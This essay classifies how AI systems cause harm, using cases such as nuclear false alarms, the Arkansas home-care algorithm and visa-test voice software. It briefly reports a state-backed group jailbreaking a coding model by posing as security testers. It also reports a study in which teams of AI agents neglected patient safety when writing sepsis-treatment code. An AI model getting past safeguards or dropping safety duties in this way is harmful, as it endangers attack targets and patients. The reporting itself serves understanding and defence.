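# How AI Systems Cause Harm With and Without Malfunctioning, and How Scenario Analysis Finds the Risks

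## Four ways an AI system can lead to harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that turns inputs into predictions, recommendations, content or decisions. Most AI systems today learn how to do this from examples. They can cause harm when they break down, as any machine can, but also when they don't. The people who should check the output may not check it. A user may use the system for a purpose its maker never intended. Circumstances may change while the software stays the same, and some systems hurt people by doing exactly what their owners want. Engineers and regulators try to find such harms in advance. One method is scenario analysis, in which they write out, step by step, how events could unfold from a given starting point and look for the places where someone gets hurt.

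Most of these distinctions are older than AI. Between 1979 and 1983, the nuclear early-warning systems of the United States and the Soviet Union produced several false alarms, including three with quite different causes. These automated systems were not AI in the modern sense, because they followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data.

### Three false alarms

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the numbers to a single integrated circuit at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran missile warning. The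 circuit cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on these alarms. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

Duty officers saw within minutes that the data made no sense, because no satellite or radar had picked up a launch and the command posts were looking at different numbers. Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. It recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

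Seven months earlier, on 9 November 1979, NORAD's own screens had shown what looked convincingly like a mass attack, because the data came from a simulated Soviet strike. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, blamed the procedure of testing software on the computers that also gave the live warnings, which let test data into the live system. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test site. According to the National Security Archive, the simulation was a software test that passed into the regular warning display, and nobody established how. This corrects newspaper reports from the time that someone had loaded the wrong tape, a version that *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) repeats. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander,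 wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of testing had not reproduced the failure, and he left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

Officials treated the two American alarms as different kinds of problem. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown attributed the November alarm to improper test procedures and the June alarms to a failure of hardware or software. He wrote that the June alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

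The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is harder to blame on a broken part or a careless test. That year the Soviet Union had connected new satellites, called Oko, to its warning system to detect the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. The designers knew that sunlight reflected from clouds and ground could look like that glow, so they chose orbits from which each satellite saw the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the earth. A rising missile would then stand out against black space, and the lower atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected sunlight along its long path to the satellite.

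Forden and colleagues think this precaution failed because the satellite Cosmos 1382, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun lined up shortly after midnight in Moscow. Near the autumn equinox, high clouds over the base could reflect sunlight like mirrors, sending far more light to the sensors than clouds normally do, with little air above them to absorb it. The system reported one launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of validating such warnings, reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing.

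The explanation is a reconstruction, and Forden and colleagues call it a guess. In its favour, the Soviet Union apparently began the following year to keep a second satellite watching the same fields from a very different angle, which would be a sensible response to reflections. Petrov himself believed that the state had rushed flawed equipment into service and that the investigators then tried to make him the scapegoat.

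### Harm, hazard, incident and scenario

Harm is damage to a person, a group, an organisation, property or the environment. It may be tangible, such as an injury or a debt, or intangible, such as discriminatory treatment. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, requires four elements for AI harm: an AI system, someone or something affected, the harm, and a link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The last requirement excludes cases such as a child running up a large bill by dialling a random number on a phone that happens to contain an AI assistant, because the assistant had no part in it.

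A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm under some conditions. NORAD's filler messages were a hazard for as long as they shared the format of a real warning, even though they caused no problem until a circuit failed. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. The nuclear alarms hurt nobody, so they would have been near misses rather than incidents even if AI had produced them. Collections of incident reports often include near misses too.

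A scenario describes a sequence of events and conditions that could happen, without predicting that they will. Some scenarios start from existing conditions, such as a known weakness in a system in everyday use, while others require conditions that do not exist yet. CSET gives the example of an American AI system accidentally launching nuclear weapons, a harm it calls speculative because no AI system controls American nuclear weapons.

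### The four routes

A route to harm is a kind of causal path from the use of an AI system to harm. The routes differ in the standard by which something counts as having gone wrong.

In a **system failure**, the system does not do what its specification requires. NORAD's circuit should have passed on zeros but passed on 2s instead.

In a **process failure**, the human or organisational process around the system fails. For example, a reviewer does not do the review, nobody keeps the data up to date, the handover to a human driver comes too late, or an appeal has no effect. Running a simulated attack on live warning computers is also a process failure.

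**Misuse** is using a system against its intended purpose, whether maliciously or carelessly. In 2023, people on the forum 4chan used a commercial voice generator, which was working properly, to make celebrities appear to say hateful things.

The fourth route to harm involves the deployment assumptions, the conditions that must hold in the system's surroundings for it to be safe. It takes two forms. In a **context change**, an assumption stops holding, and previously harmless behaviour becomes harmful. In **correct-operation harm**, the system meets its specification in the setting it was built for but still harms someone. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes scheduling software at the coffee chain Starbucks that matched shifts to predicted customer traffic. The software helped the company control costs but left employees with working hours that kept changing, often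 at short notice.

The 1983 alarm is closest to context change, because the satellite processed light that night as it did on any other, although the light was different. But the change was not lasting, since an equinox comes twice a year. The assumption that a grazing view would keep out sunlight had been wrong for a few days every year from the start.

Identifying misuse requires a settled definition of a system's purpose. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider means the system to have, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system and markets it under their own name. The provider's statements in the instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation determine the intended purpose, so an advertising claim can widen it. The Act also defines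 reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Such misuse need not be malicious. A plausible example is a nurse who runs a triage tool on patients younger than its instructions allow.

### Sorting a case

Five questions sort most cases:

1. Did the system do what its specification required? If not, there was a system failure.
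2. Did the people and organisations around it do their part? If not, there was a process failure.
3. Did anyone use it against its intended purpose? That is misuse.
4. Had something in the surroundings changed, so that a deployment assumption no longer held? That is a context change.
5. Would the harm have come about even with the system meeting its specification in the setting it was built for? That is correct-operation harm.

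Published accounts of the same incident can differ on how the harm came about, so it is a mistake to stop at the first route that fits. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. CSET attributes the death to a system failure, in which the model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the victim late. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, write that the software dismissed the pedestrian as a false detection. On their account, someone had made the software less cautious because reacting to too many false detections had made the ride jerky.

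Zwetsloot and Dafoe report in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. This is a process failure, and it complicates the first question, because the car's failure to use its emergency brake was not a malfunction if the engineers' decision counts as part of the specification.

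The June 1980 alarm also fits more than one route. A circuit failed, but the National Security Archive records that the Pentagon also blamed faulty message design, and GAO found too few software checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, and SAC told its officers only afterwards to compare NORAD's messages, under most conditions, with data straight from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater nonetheless concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people caught the error. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive reports, thinks that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting organisational failings, and that the same alarm could have gone worse during a crisis. His argument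 seems stronger. Human review did work in June 1980, but the error was fairly easy to catch because the false numbers were erratic and the sensors showed no attack.

### What "works as intended" means for a learned system

All five questions depend on knowing what the system was meant to do. For software that learns from data, this is often unclear, partly because it is unclear whose intention counts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the "developer or user" intends. The developer and the user can intend opposite things, as when a user talks a chatbot past its safeguards. The definition also omits the intentions of people like the Starbucks employees, who were neither developers nor, in any useful sense, users.

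Scott and Yampolskiy apply their definition of failure inconsistently. They adopt a strict engineering definition from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, under which a system fails when it does not perform an expected function for a specified time under specified conditions. Yet they later call Chinese censorship software a failure because many Western observers would consider its consequences socially harmful, while granting that it has "exactly its intended effect". They also count the Starbucks scheduler as a failure, whereas Hoffmann treats it as a system that functioned. If every harmful system counts as a failure, engineers can no longer use the word to tell whether a system has anything to repair. It is more useful to say that the censorship software works and does harm.

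A learned model can make errors and still meet its specification. The author of a conventional program can often state what it must do with each kind of input. A learned model gets its behaviour from its training data, and even its developers often cannot explain that behaviour or anticipate how it will fail. They can instead promise a level of performance over many cases. If a hospital buys a tool whose specification allows it to miss five tumours in every hundred, and it misses four, the tool has met its specification even though four patients got a wrong answer.

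The designers of the American missile warning system faced the same choice. Satellites sensitive enough to miss no launch will also react to other sources of infrared light, and the designers accepted that. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between command posts from January 1979 to June 1980, all prompted by real physical phenomena that the sensors had picked up or by changes to the sensors themselves. Officers dealt with these every day. False data from computers and communications equipment was a separate problem, which NORAD spokesmen thought might occur two or three times a year.

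The same distinction can apply to learned systems. If a specification states an error rate and the system stays within it, harm from a single error counts as harm from correct operation, because somebody accepted it in advance. If the system exceeds that rate, or no one set a rate for that use, the case for calling the error a system failure is much stronger. A specification that sets only an average error rate would not capture differences between groups. Hoffmann cites the news organisation ProPublica's finding that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants.

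Conditions of use matter as much as rates. Bengio and colleagues treat a model's misclassification of images after a shift in background lighting as a reliability problem. Under Leveson's definition, it is a failure only if the specification covered the new lighting; otherwise it is a context change. Likewise, the Soviet satellites failed to meet their specification if it required them to reject reflected sunlight on every day of the year, but not if it assumed that the viewing angle would deal with sunlight.

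### Other classifications

Three other schemes include many of the same harms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start with the common division between accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where people use it unethically. They add a third category, structure, which is how a technology shapes people's incentives and surroundings. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and checked them against a random sample of 200. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

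| Route | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hoffmann | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | Accident | AI failures; attacks on AI systems, where the attack makes the system go wrong | Malfunctions |
| Process failure | No separate category; the pressures behind it count as structure | Failures of human oversight | No separate category; uncritical trust in AI output appears under systemic risks |
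| Misuse | Misuse | AI misuse, malicious only; attacks on AI systems | Malicious use |
| Context change | Mostly accident | Integration harm, or AI failures if performance degrades | Mostly malfunctions |
| Correct-operation harm | Structure | Integration harm; harm by design | Systemic risks |

The fit is rough, and worst in the bottom row. Integration harm is Hoffmann's term for the unintended side effects of putting a working system into a particular setting. Harm by design covers systems whose developers intend the harm, such as weapons or apps that make fake nude images of real people. Both kinds of system can meet their specifications, so both count as causing correct-operation harm. But a ban suits the nude-image app and would be an odd response to a shift scheduler. Outsiders also struggle to tell the categories apart. They seldom know which model produced a harmful output, so they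 cannot tell whether someone misused an ordinary model or built one to cause harm. They also cannot see what the developer foresaw. In borderline cases, Hoffmann assumes the harm was unintended unless there is evidence otherwise.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, while the AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, however that harm arises.

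Neither of the newer schemes has an obvious category for careless users, and careless developers are hard to place in the older division. In the online discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one commenter takes the post's point to be that much of the danger may lie in events that are negligent but unintended, which fall between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. This dispute is about fault, which cannot be determined from the four routes alone. Negligence can be behind a bad circuit, an unread warning or a shift schedule, and identifying the route does not establish who should have foreseen the harm.

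## System failure, process failure and misuse

### Errors, decline, bias and wrong goals

A system failure starts in the software's code, data or objective. The simplest kind is an error in a particular case. Hoffmann counts at least eleven incidents in the AI Incident Database in which police wrongly arrested someone after facial recognition matched the wrong face.

Performance can also degrade over time. In 2011 Idaho introduced a tool that turned an assessment of a disabled person's needs into a budget for care at home. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that officials knew they had to recalibrate the tool every year to keep up with the cost of care, but didn't. This is also a process failure, because the officials neglected the tool's upkeep.

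Bias is error that falls more heavily on some groups than on others, as ProPublica found with COMPAS. One source of bias is a wrongly specified goal, when designers build software around a stand-in for what they want. The American company Optum built a tool to find the patients with the most complex medical needs so that they could get extra care, and it measured need by the cost of a patient's care. But the health system spends less on chronically ill Black patients than on equally ill white ones, partly because Black patients have had less access to care, so the tool underestimated how sick they were. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that researchers calculated that removing the bias would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7 to 46.5. The software ran as coded but did not serve its designers' purpose.

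A mistake in software recurs for everyone whose details trigger it, so it can harm more people than a nurse who misjudges one patient. Brown and colleagues cite a Michigan system that made roughly 48,000 accusations of unemployment fraud in 2013, five times as many as its predecessor. A state review later found that 93% of the newer system's fraud findings were wrong.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled and elderly people who would otherwise need a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse decided how many hours each person got. State officials thought this invited favouritism, so they replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm from InterRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how an assessor asked a long list of questions, about 60 of which affected the result. A kind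 of flowchart then used those answers to sort people into categories, each with a set number of hours. The algorithm determined how much more care one category received than another, but the state chose the actual number of hours.

For some people, a score of three instead of four on a single item meant dozens fewer hours of care a month. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016), 47% of participants lost hours. The algorithm applied to about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the lawyer who led the case against the state describes clients who lay in their own waste, got bed sores because nobody turned them, and missed medical appointments.

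Only some of these cuts were errors. Lecher reports two faults. The software vendor had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The vendor's president accepted the blame. The vendor had also installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Brant Fries, the president of InterRAI, told the state that this omission had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries. He denied that it was an error, because New York used the same version and he thought the choice between the two versions was marginal.

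Hoffmann combines the two faults and reports incorrect calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Most of that figure therefore comes from the diabetes omission, which is a system failure only if Arkansas had specified the other version. The vendor's president said that, as far as his company knew, it was doing things the right way.

The faults came to light only because people sued. In court, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid asked Fries to work out which category one of the plaintiffs, Ethel Jacobs, belonged in. Jacobs was a bedridden 90-year-old whose care had dropped from 46 hours a week to 35. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the system had used the wrong calculation and said the state would restore her hours.

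The ordinary appeals process had not found any faults in the software. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. Neither the people appealing nor the nurses could see how the software had reached its results, so they could not show that it was wrong. Officials who later learned of the cerebral palsy fault discussed in internal emails whether people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to compensation.

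A trial run would probably have caught the coding fault. The state could have run the previous year's assessments through the new software, compared the results with the nurses' decisions and investigated the largest differences. De Liban told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026) that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. Fries had advised the state to phase in the changes and let staff adjust the results, but he says officials ignored him. For errors that testing misses, Hoffmann recommends a complaints procedure with human review. Arkansas had appeals, so a procedure alone is not enough, and whoever hears the complaint must also be able to redo the calculation.

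The courts objected more to the lack of notice than to the algorithm's calculations. A federal judge found that the state had not properly told people how it now set their hours, and in May 2018 a state judge barred the state from using the algorithm because it had given the public too little notice. Arkansas moved to another system in 2019. De Liban told The Markup that about 30% of the people who had previously qualified then lost their eligibility under a new algorithm.

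Cases like the one in Arkansas have occurred elsewhere. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examined 71 court dockets on disability, unemployment and food benefits. She found that results departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or the system's limits led to errors in translating legal rules into code. American states are now giving more of this work to AI because stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks take effect in 2027. Axios notes that a small discrepancy, such as slightly different incomes on two applications, can cause people to lose benefits they are entitled to.

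An expert witness can trace a mistake in a flowchart by hand, but can't do the same with a large language model, the kind of learned system behind chatbots. One of the most common faults of these models is stating a guess as a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In the firm's results from autumn 2026, some leading models guessed often, while others usually declined to answer. A model with a high guessing rate can still make few false statements if it knows a great deal, because the rate covers only the questions it couldn't answer correctly. But a reader can't tell the guesses from the other answers, so someone has to check them all against a source.

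### How human review goes wrong

A process failure begins when the process around an AI system fails to check its output. Psychologists have described two habits that interfere with checking. Automation bias is the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is. Anchoring is the tendency to take the machine's answer as a starting point and stay close to it. Hoffmann sees both in the British government's cancellation of thousands of visas over alleged cheating in an English test.

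In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed organised cheating in TOEIC, a test that foreign students could use to prove their English for a visa. Some candidates had sent a fluent speaker in their place. ETS, the test's provider, ran voice recognition software over its recordings to find voices that appeared more than once. According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97% of the recordings, and human reviewers declared more than half of these tests invalid even though the flag rate was obviously abnormal.

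The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives a different sequence of events. The software flagged 88% of the 66,471 tests. Two listeners then independently checked each flagged recording, and ETS reported that they confirmed 58% of the flags and had at least some doubt about the rest. ETS then reclassified some results to fit the pattern at each test centre. It finally classed 58% of the British tests as "invalid" and 39% as "questionable", and cleared 2,222. The 97% figure is the sum of those two classes, so it describes the outcome after human review.

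This makes automation bias a weaker explanation, because listeners who doubted 42% of the flags were not simply agreeing with the software. Much of the cheating was also real. Courts had convicted 25 organisers by 2019, and 92% of the people with invalid results had the scores of fluent speakers, as a stand-in would. The listeners may still have trusted the software too much, but nobody can tell how much, because ETS ran no pilot and used no control group. ETS could have mixed in recordings of people known to have taken their own test and counted how many the software and the listeners wrongly identified as cheats.

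Without that, the experts could only guess at the error rate. One working for the National Union of Students thought the software could have been wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. An expert for the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, put the share of people wrongly identified at well under 1%, but his calculation started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on a different ETS test. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed.

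The clearer process failure was at the Home Office. For two years it revoked the visas of people with invalid results without asking an expert whether the voice evidence was sound. Some of the accused could appeal only from abroad, until the courts ruled in December 2017 that such appeals did not protect their rights. By March 2019 at least 11,000 test-takers had left the country, including about 2,500 who were forcibly removed, though some may have left for unrelated reasons. People with invalid or questionable results won about 40% of the first-level appeals that reached court. The Home Office examined why it lost in only the first 385 of its defeats. In 17% of those cases the person had proved their innocence, and in another 57% the Home Office had not proved the cheating.

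The dispute continues. In January 2026 the Home Office again submitted the ETS results as evidence, in the High Court case *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026). Garden Court Chambers' *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office* reports that the court barred the Home Office from repeating its fraud allegations against people who had already convinced a tribunal that they did not cheat.

### Reviewers who cannot act on what they see

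A reviewer can also spot a wrong answer and go along with it. NarxCare, an American tool, uses prescription records to score each patient's risk of opioid misuse and overdose. Its maker says the score should inform decisions about care, not automate them. Hoffmann points out that many states require doctors to consult the tool before they prescribe controlled drugs, and that in some states the police can search the data without a warrant and use it to prosecute doctors and patients. Doctors risk their licence if they prescribe against a high score, but risk very little if they refuse. Prescriptions have fallen even for people who legitimately need them, and some patients with chronic pain or several severe illnesses now struggle to get their medicine. Training doctors about automation bias would do little here, since they may already disbelieve the score. They need protection when they override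 it for a good reason.

Drivers using driver-assistance software can have too little time to intervene. The software steers and brakes while the driver watches, ready to take over. People are bad at watching passively for long periods, and the more they trust the system, the less they watch. American safety investigators call this automation complacency and blame it at least partly on manufacturers' design choices. Hoffmann reports many crashes in which the car handed control back less than one second before impact. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres in a second, so the driver was formally responsible but had no chance to react. Cars have to be designed to keep the driver's attention and give warnings early enough for a person to respond.

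In most offices, people check AI output poorly for less dramatic reasons. Government Communications' *Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*, by the British civil servants who built a writing assistant for government communicators, illustrates these reasons with invented cases. In one, a manager uses AI to sift job applications. Her employer requires managers to check the scores but makes the training optional. She changes none of the scores because each comes with a plausible reason and she assumes her employer wouldn't have supplied an unreliable tool. In another, an analyst with an urgent deadline pastes AI research into a briefing after a quick look for obvious mistakes. In a third, the head of a team cuts staff because he or she expects AI assistants to do the work. The remaining staff are too stretched to do it well and too worried about their jobs to object.

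These stories point to causes that an employer can change, such as deadlines, training and staffing, but they don't show how often such things happen. The civil servants argue that human reviewers are useful only if they have enough time, the right expertise and the authority to challenge the output.

The biases themselves are harder to correct. Hoffmann cites research in which software explained its recommendations to help people judge them, and the explanations made the biases worse. People who know little about AI tend to rely on it too much, while people who know more sometimes distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate. Government Communications also cites research on American judges who reviewed an algorithm's bail recommendations. In that research, 90% of the judges' overrides introduced more bias, so a high override rate doesn't prove that oversight works.

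### Teams of AI agents

Some organisations now also hand the surrounding process to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and let one agent divide the work among the others. Human groups are prone to diffusion of responsibility, where each member leaves a problem to somebody else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of agents have the same weakness.

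In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to at least $1,445. The researchers could therefore tell from the finished program which goal the agents had put first.

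In one arrangement, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent split the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent, and the coders had no direct contact with each other. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and still attract readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from one agent,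 or from a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave.

To find the cause, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, identified harm to patients and tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, teams trailed single agents by an average of 24 points on the sepsis task, and the gap fell to 4 points when the researchers statistically adjusted for the three behaviours. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its judgments with quotations. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

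Each agent obediently wrote only the part it was given, which is usually what a user wants. Neither a group chat nor extra reviewers reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program before dividing the work and also put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's files. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams up to the level of the single agents. NarxCare's doctors lack a similar fix, one that gives somebody both the duty and the power to act. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on goals that they had deliberately set against each other, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

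### Misuse

Misuse starts with the user, and the system may work perfectly. Hoffmann describes antisemitic groups who posted pictures of portable ovens online, labeled as baby strollers for Jewish families. No such product exists, so Google's image search found no other pictures matching the phrase and put the ovens at the top. The search engine matched the words of a query to the words beside a picture, as its engineers intended, so testing it for errors would have found none.

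General-purpose models are useful for malicious purposes because they do so many things well. Microsoft and OpenAI have reported that state-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China used ChatGPT to help deceive people in the defence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency industries. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more recent case, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them, having told the model that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company. This kind of misuse harms people who have never used the system and don't know that it played a part, so they can't complain to its provider. The main safeguards therefore depend on the provider, which can limit what the model will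 produce, restrict access to the most capable models, and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour.

Careless misuse needs different safeguards, because the user has nothing to hide. NarxCare is an example of careless misuse as well as process failure. A doctor under pressure who lets the score decide is using it against its maker's stated purpose, but without malice. Providers often respond with terms and conditions that make users promise to check the output. According to Government Communications, these are unlikely to help much, since few people read them. Building the limit into the product works better. For example, a triage tool for adults can refuse to accept a child's age. An employer can also require training before giving anyone access.

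Attacks interfere with the system itself. Security specialists distinguish attacks that extract confidential information, corrupt the system's behaviour or stop it from working. Researchers have shown that they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer towards oncoming traffic. If a malicious person did this, the passenger would experience it as a system failure. Most attacks in the AI Incident Database took place in experiments and hurt nobody. The common exception is jailbreaking, in which users word their requests to get around a model's safeguards, often as a first step to misuse.

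Companies fix known weaknesses in conventional software with patches. For a learned model, an effective patch may not exist, or it may make the model worse at other things. A defence against one attack also often fails against a similar one. Hoffmann therefore advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to base important outputs on several independent inputs. NORAD's officers had such inputs in June 1980, when they could check the false missile count against satellite and radar data.

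Using a system built to harm, such as a weapon or a nude-image app, is not misuse, because the user is doing what the developer intended. Safeguards against misuse therefore don't address the harm. Governments can ban such a system or, where they accept the harm, as with weapons in a lawful war, set rules on who may use it and who is responsible for the result. The harmful design can also be less obvious. Shoppers see only a list of goods, but online marketplaces including Naver, Coupang and Amazon India have faced accusations of rigging their search results to favour their own products.

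### Why blocking misuse also blocks legitimate use

A model has access to a request but not to the intention behind it. A fraudulent email that asks someone to confirm their bank details reads much like a real one from a bank, and malicious code uses many of the same techniques as ordinary code. If two people send the same words for opposite reasons, a filter that checks only the words has to allow both or block both. Researchers call this the misuse-use trade-off. Hoffmann concludes that, with current technology, a system that nobody could misuse would often be barely useful for legitimate purposes.

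The trade-off is harsher when misuse is rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 requests for help with computer security come from criminals. A filter that stops 90% of the criminal requests and wrongly stops 5% of the rest will block 9 criminal requests and about 500 legitimate ones. A stricter filter might catch the tenth criminal request but would also block several hundred more legitimate ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage one criminal can do and whether he could easily get the same help elsewhere. For this reason, Hoffmann wants developers to measure how much a model adds to the tools people already have.

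The trade-off is harder for some requests than for others. Legitimate users lose almost nothing when a model refuses to make nude images of real people, but refusing to look for weaknesses in software would hurt the people who repair them. In cases like the second, a provider can do better by learning more about its users, for instance by limiting a capable model to organisations whose identity it has checked. It can't rely on what users say about themselves in the conversation, as Anthropic found with the supposed security company. But identity checks also exclude some legitimate users, such as independent researchers and small firms that can't easily prove who they are.

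People can even misuse the safeguards. TikTok sometimes removes a video automatically when enough users report it, whether or not it breaks the rules. Hoffmann describes how right-wing trolls organised mass reports against creators from minority groups to trigger these removals. Creators could appeal and win, but the penalties still grew with the number of reports, up to account deletion.

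## Harm when the surroundings change and the system does not

A system can pass its tests, have careful reviewers and honest users, and still start to cause harm because an assumption about its deployment is no longer true. The assumption may be about how common a disease is among the patients, or what a doctor does after an alarm. Developers write down some of these assumptions and never think of others.

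### The mix of cases changes

Statisticians describe such changes with two quantities. Let x be the information a system receives about a case, such as a scan, and y the outcome it is meant to predict, such as whether the patient has cancer. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each outcome given the input.

A **covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a diagnostic tool misdiagnoses 2% of patients over 60 and 12% of younger ones, because its developers had few scans of younger people to train it on. If 90% of patients are over 60, its overall error rate is 3%. If the hospital then opens a sports clinic and half the patients are young, the error rate rises to 7%, even though neither the tool nor the relationship between scans and correct diagnoses has changed.

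The **base rate** is the share of cases that are positive. Take a tool with a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it raises an alarm for 90% of the people who have the disease, and a specificity of 95%, which means that it raises no alarm for 95% of those who don't. Here is what happens when 10,000 people take the test:

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
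| True alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 67% | 15% |

If the base rate is p, the share of alarms that are true is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)). When p falls from 10% to 1%, the number of false alarms hardly changes, but a doctor who starts treatment after every alarm goes from giving one needless treatment for every two useful ones to giving eleven for every two. Rerunning the original tests would reveal nothing wrong, because the tool's sensitivity and specificity have not changed since the hospital bought it.

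When a disease becomes more common, the danger shifts to the people the tool clears. About 1.2% of them are ill when the base rate is 10%, but 4.3% are ill when it is 30%.

A falling base rate shows up as fewer alarms. In the example, the tool raises 1,350 alarms per 10,000 people before the change and 585 after it. Staff who know the tool's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the base rate from the alarm rate, without knowing which patients are ill. They subtract 5 percentage points and divide by 0.85, which turns 13.5% into 10% and 5.85% into 1%. The estimate goes wrong if the kind of illness has also changed in a way that lowers sensitivity, for instance if the remaining cases are mostly early ones that are harder to see.

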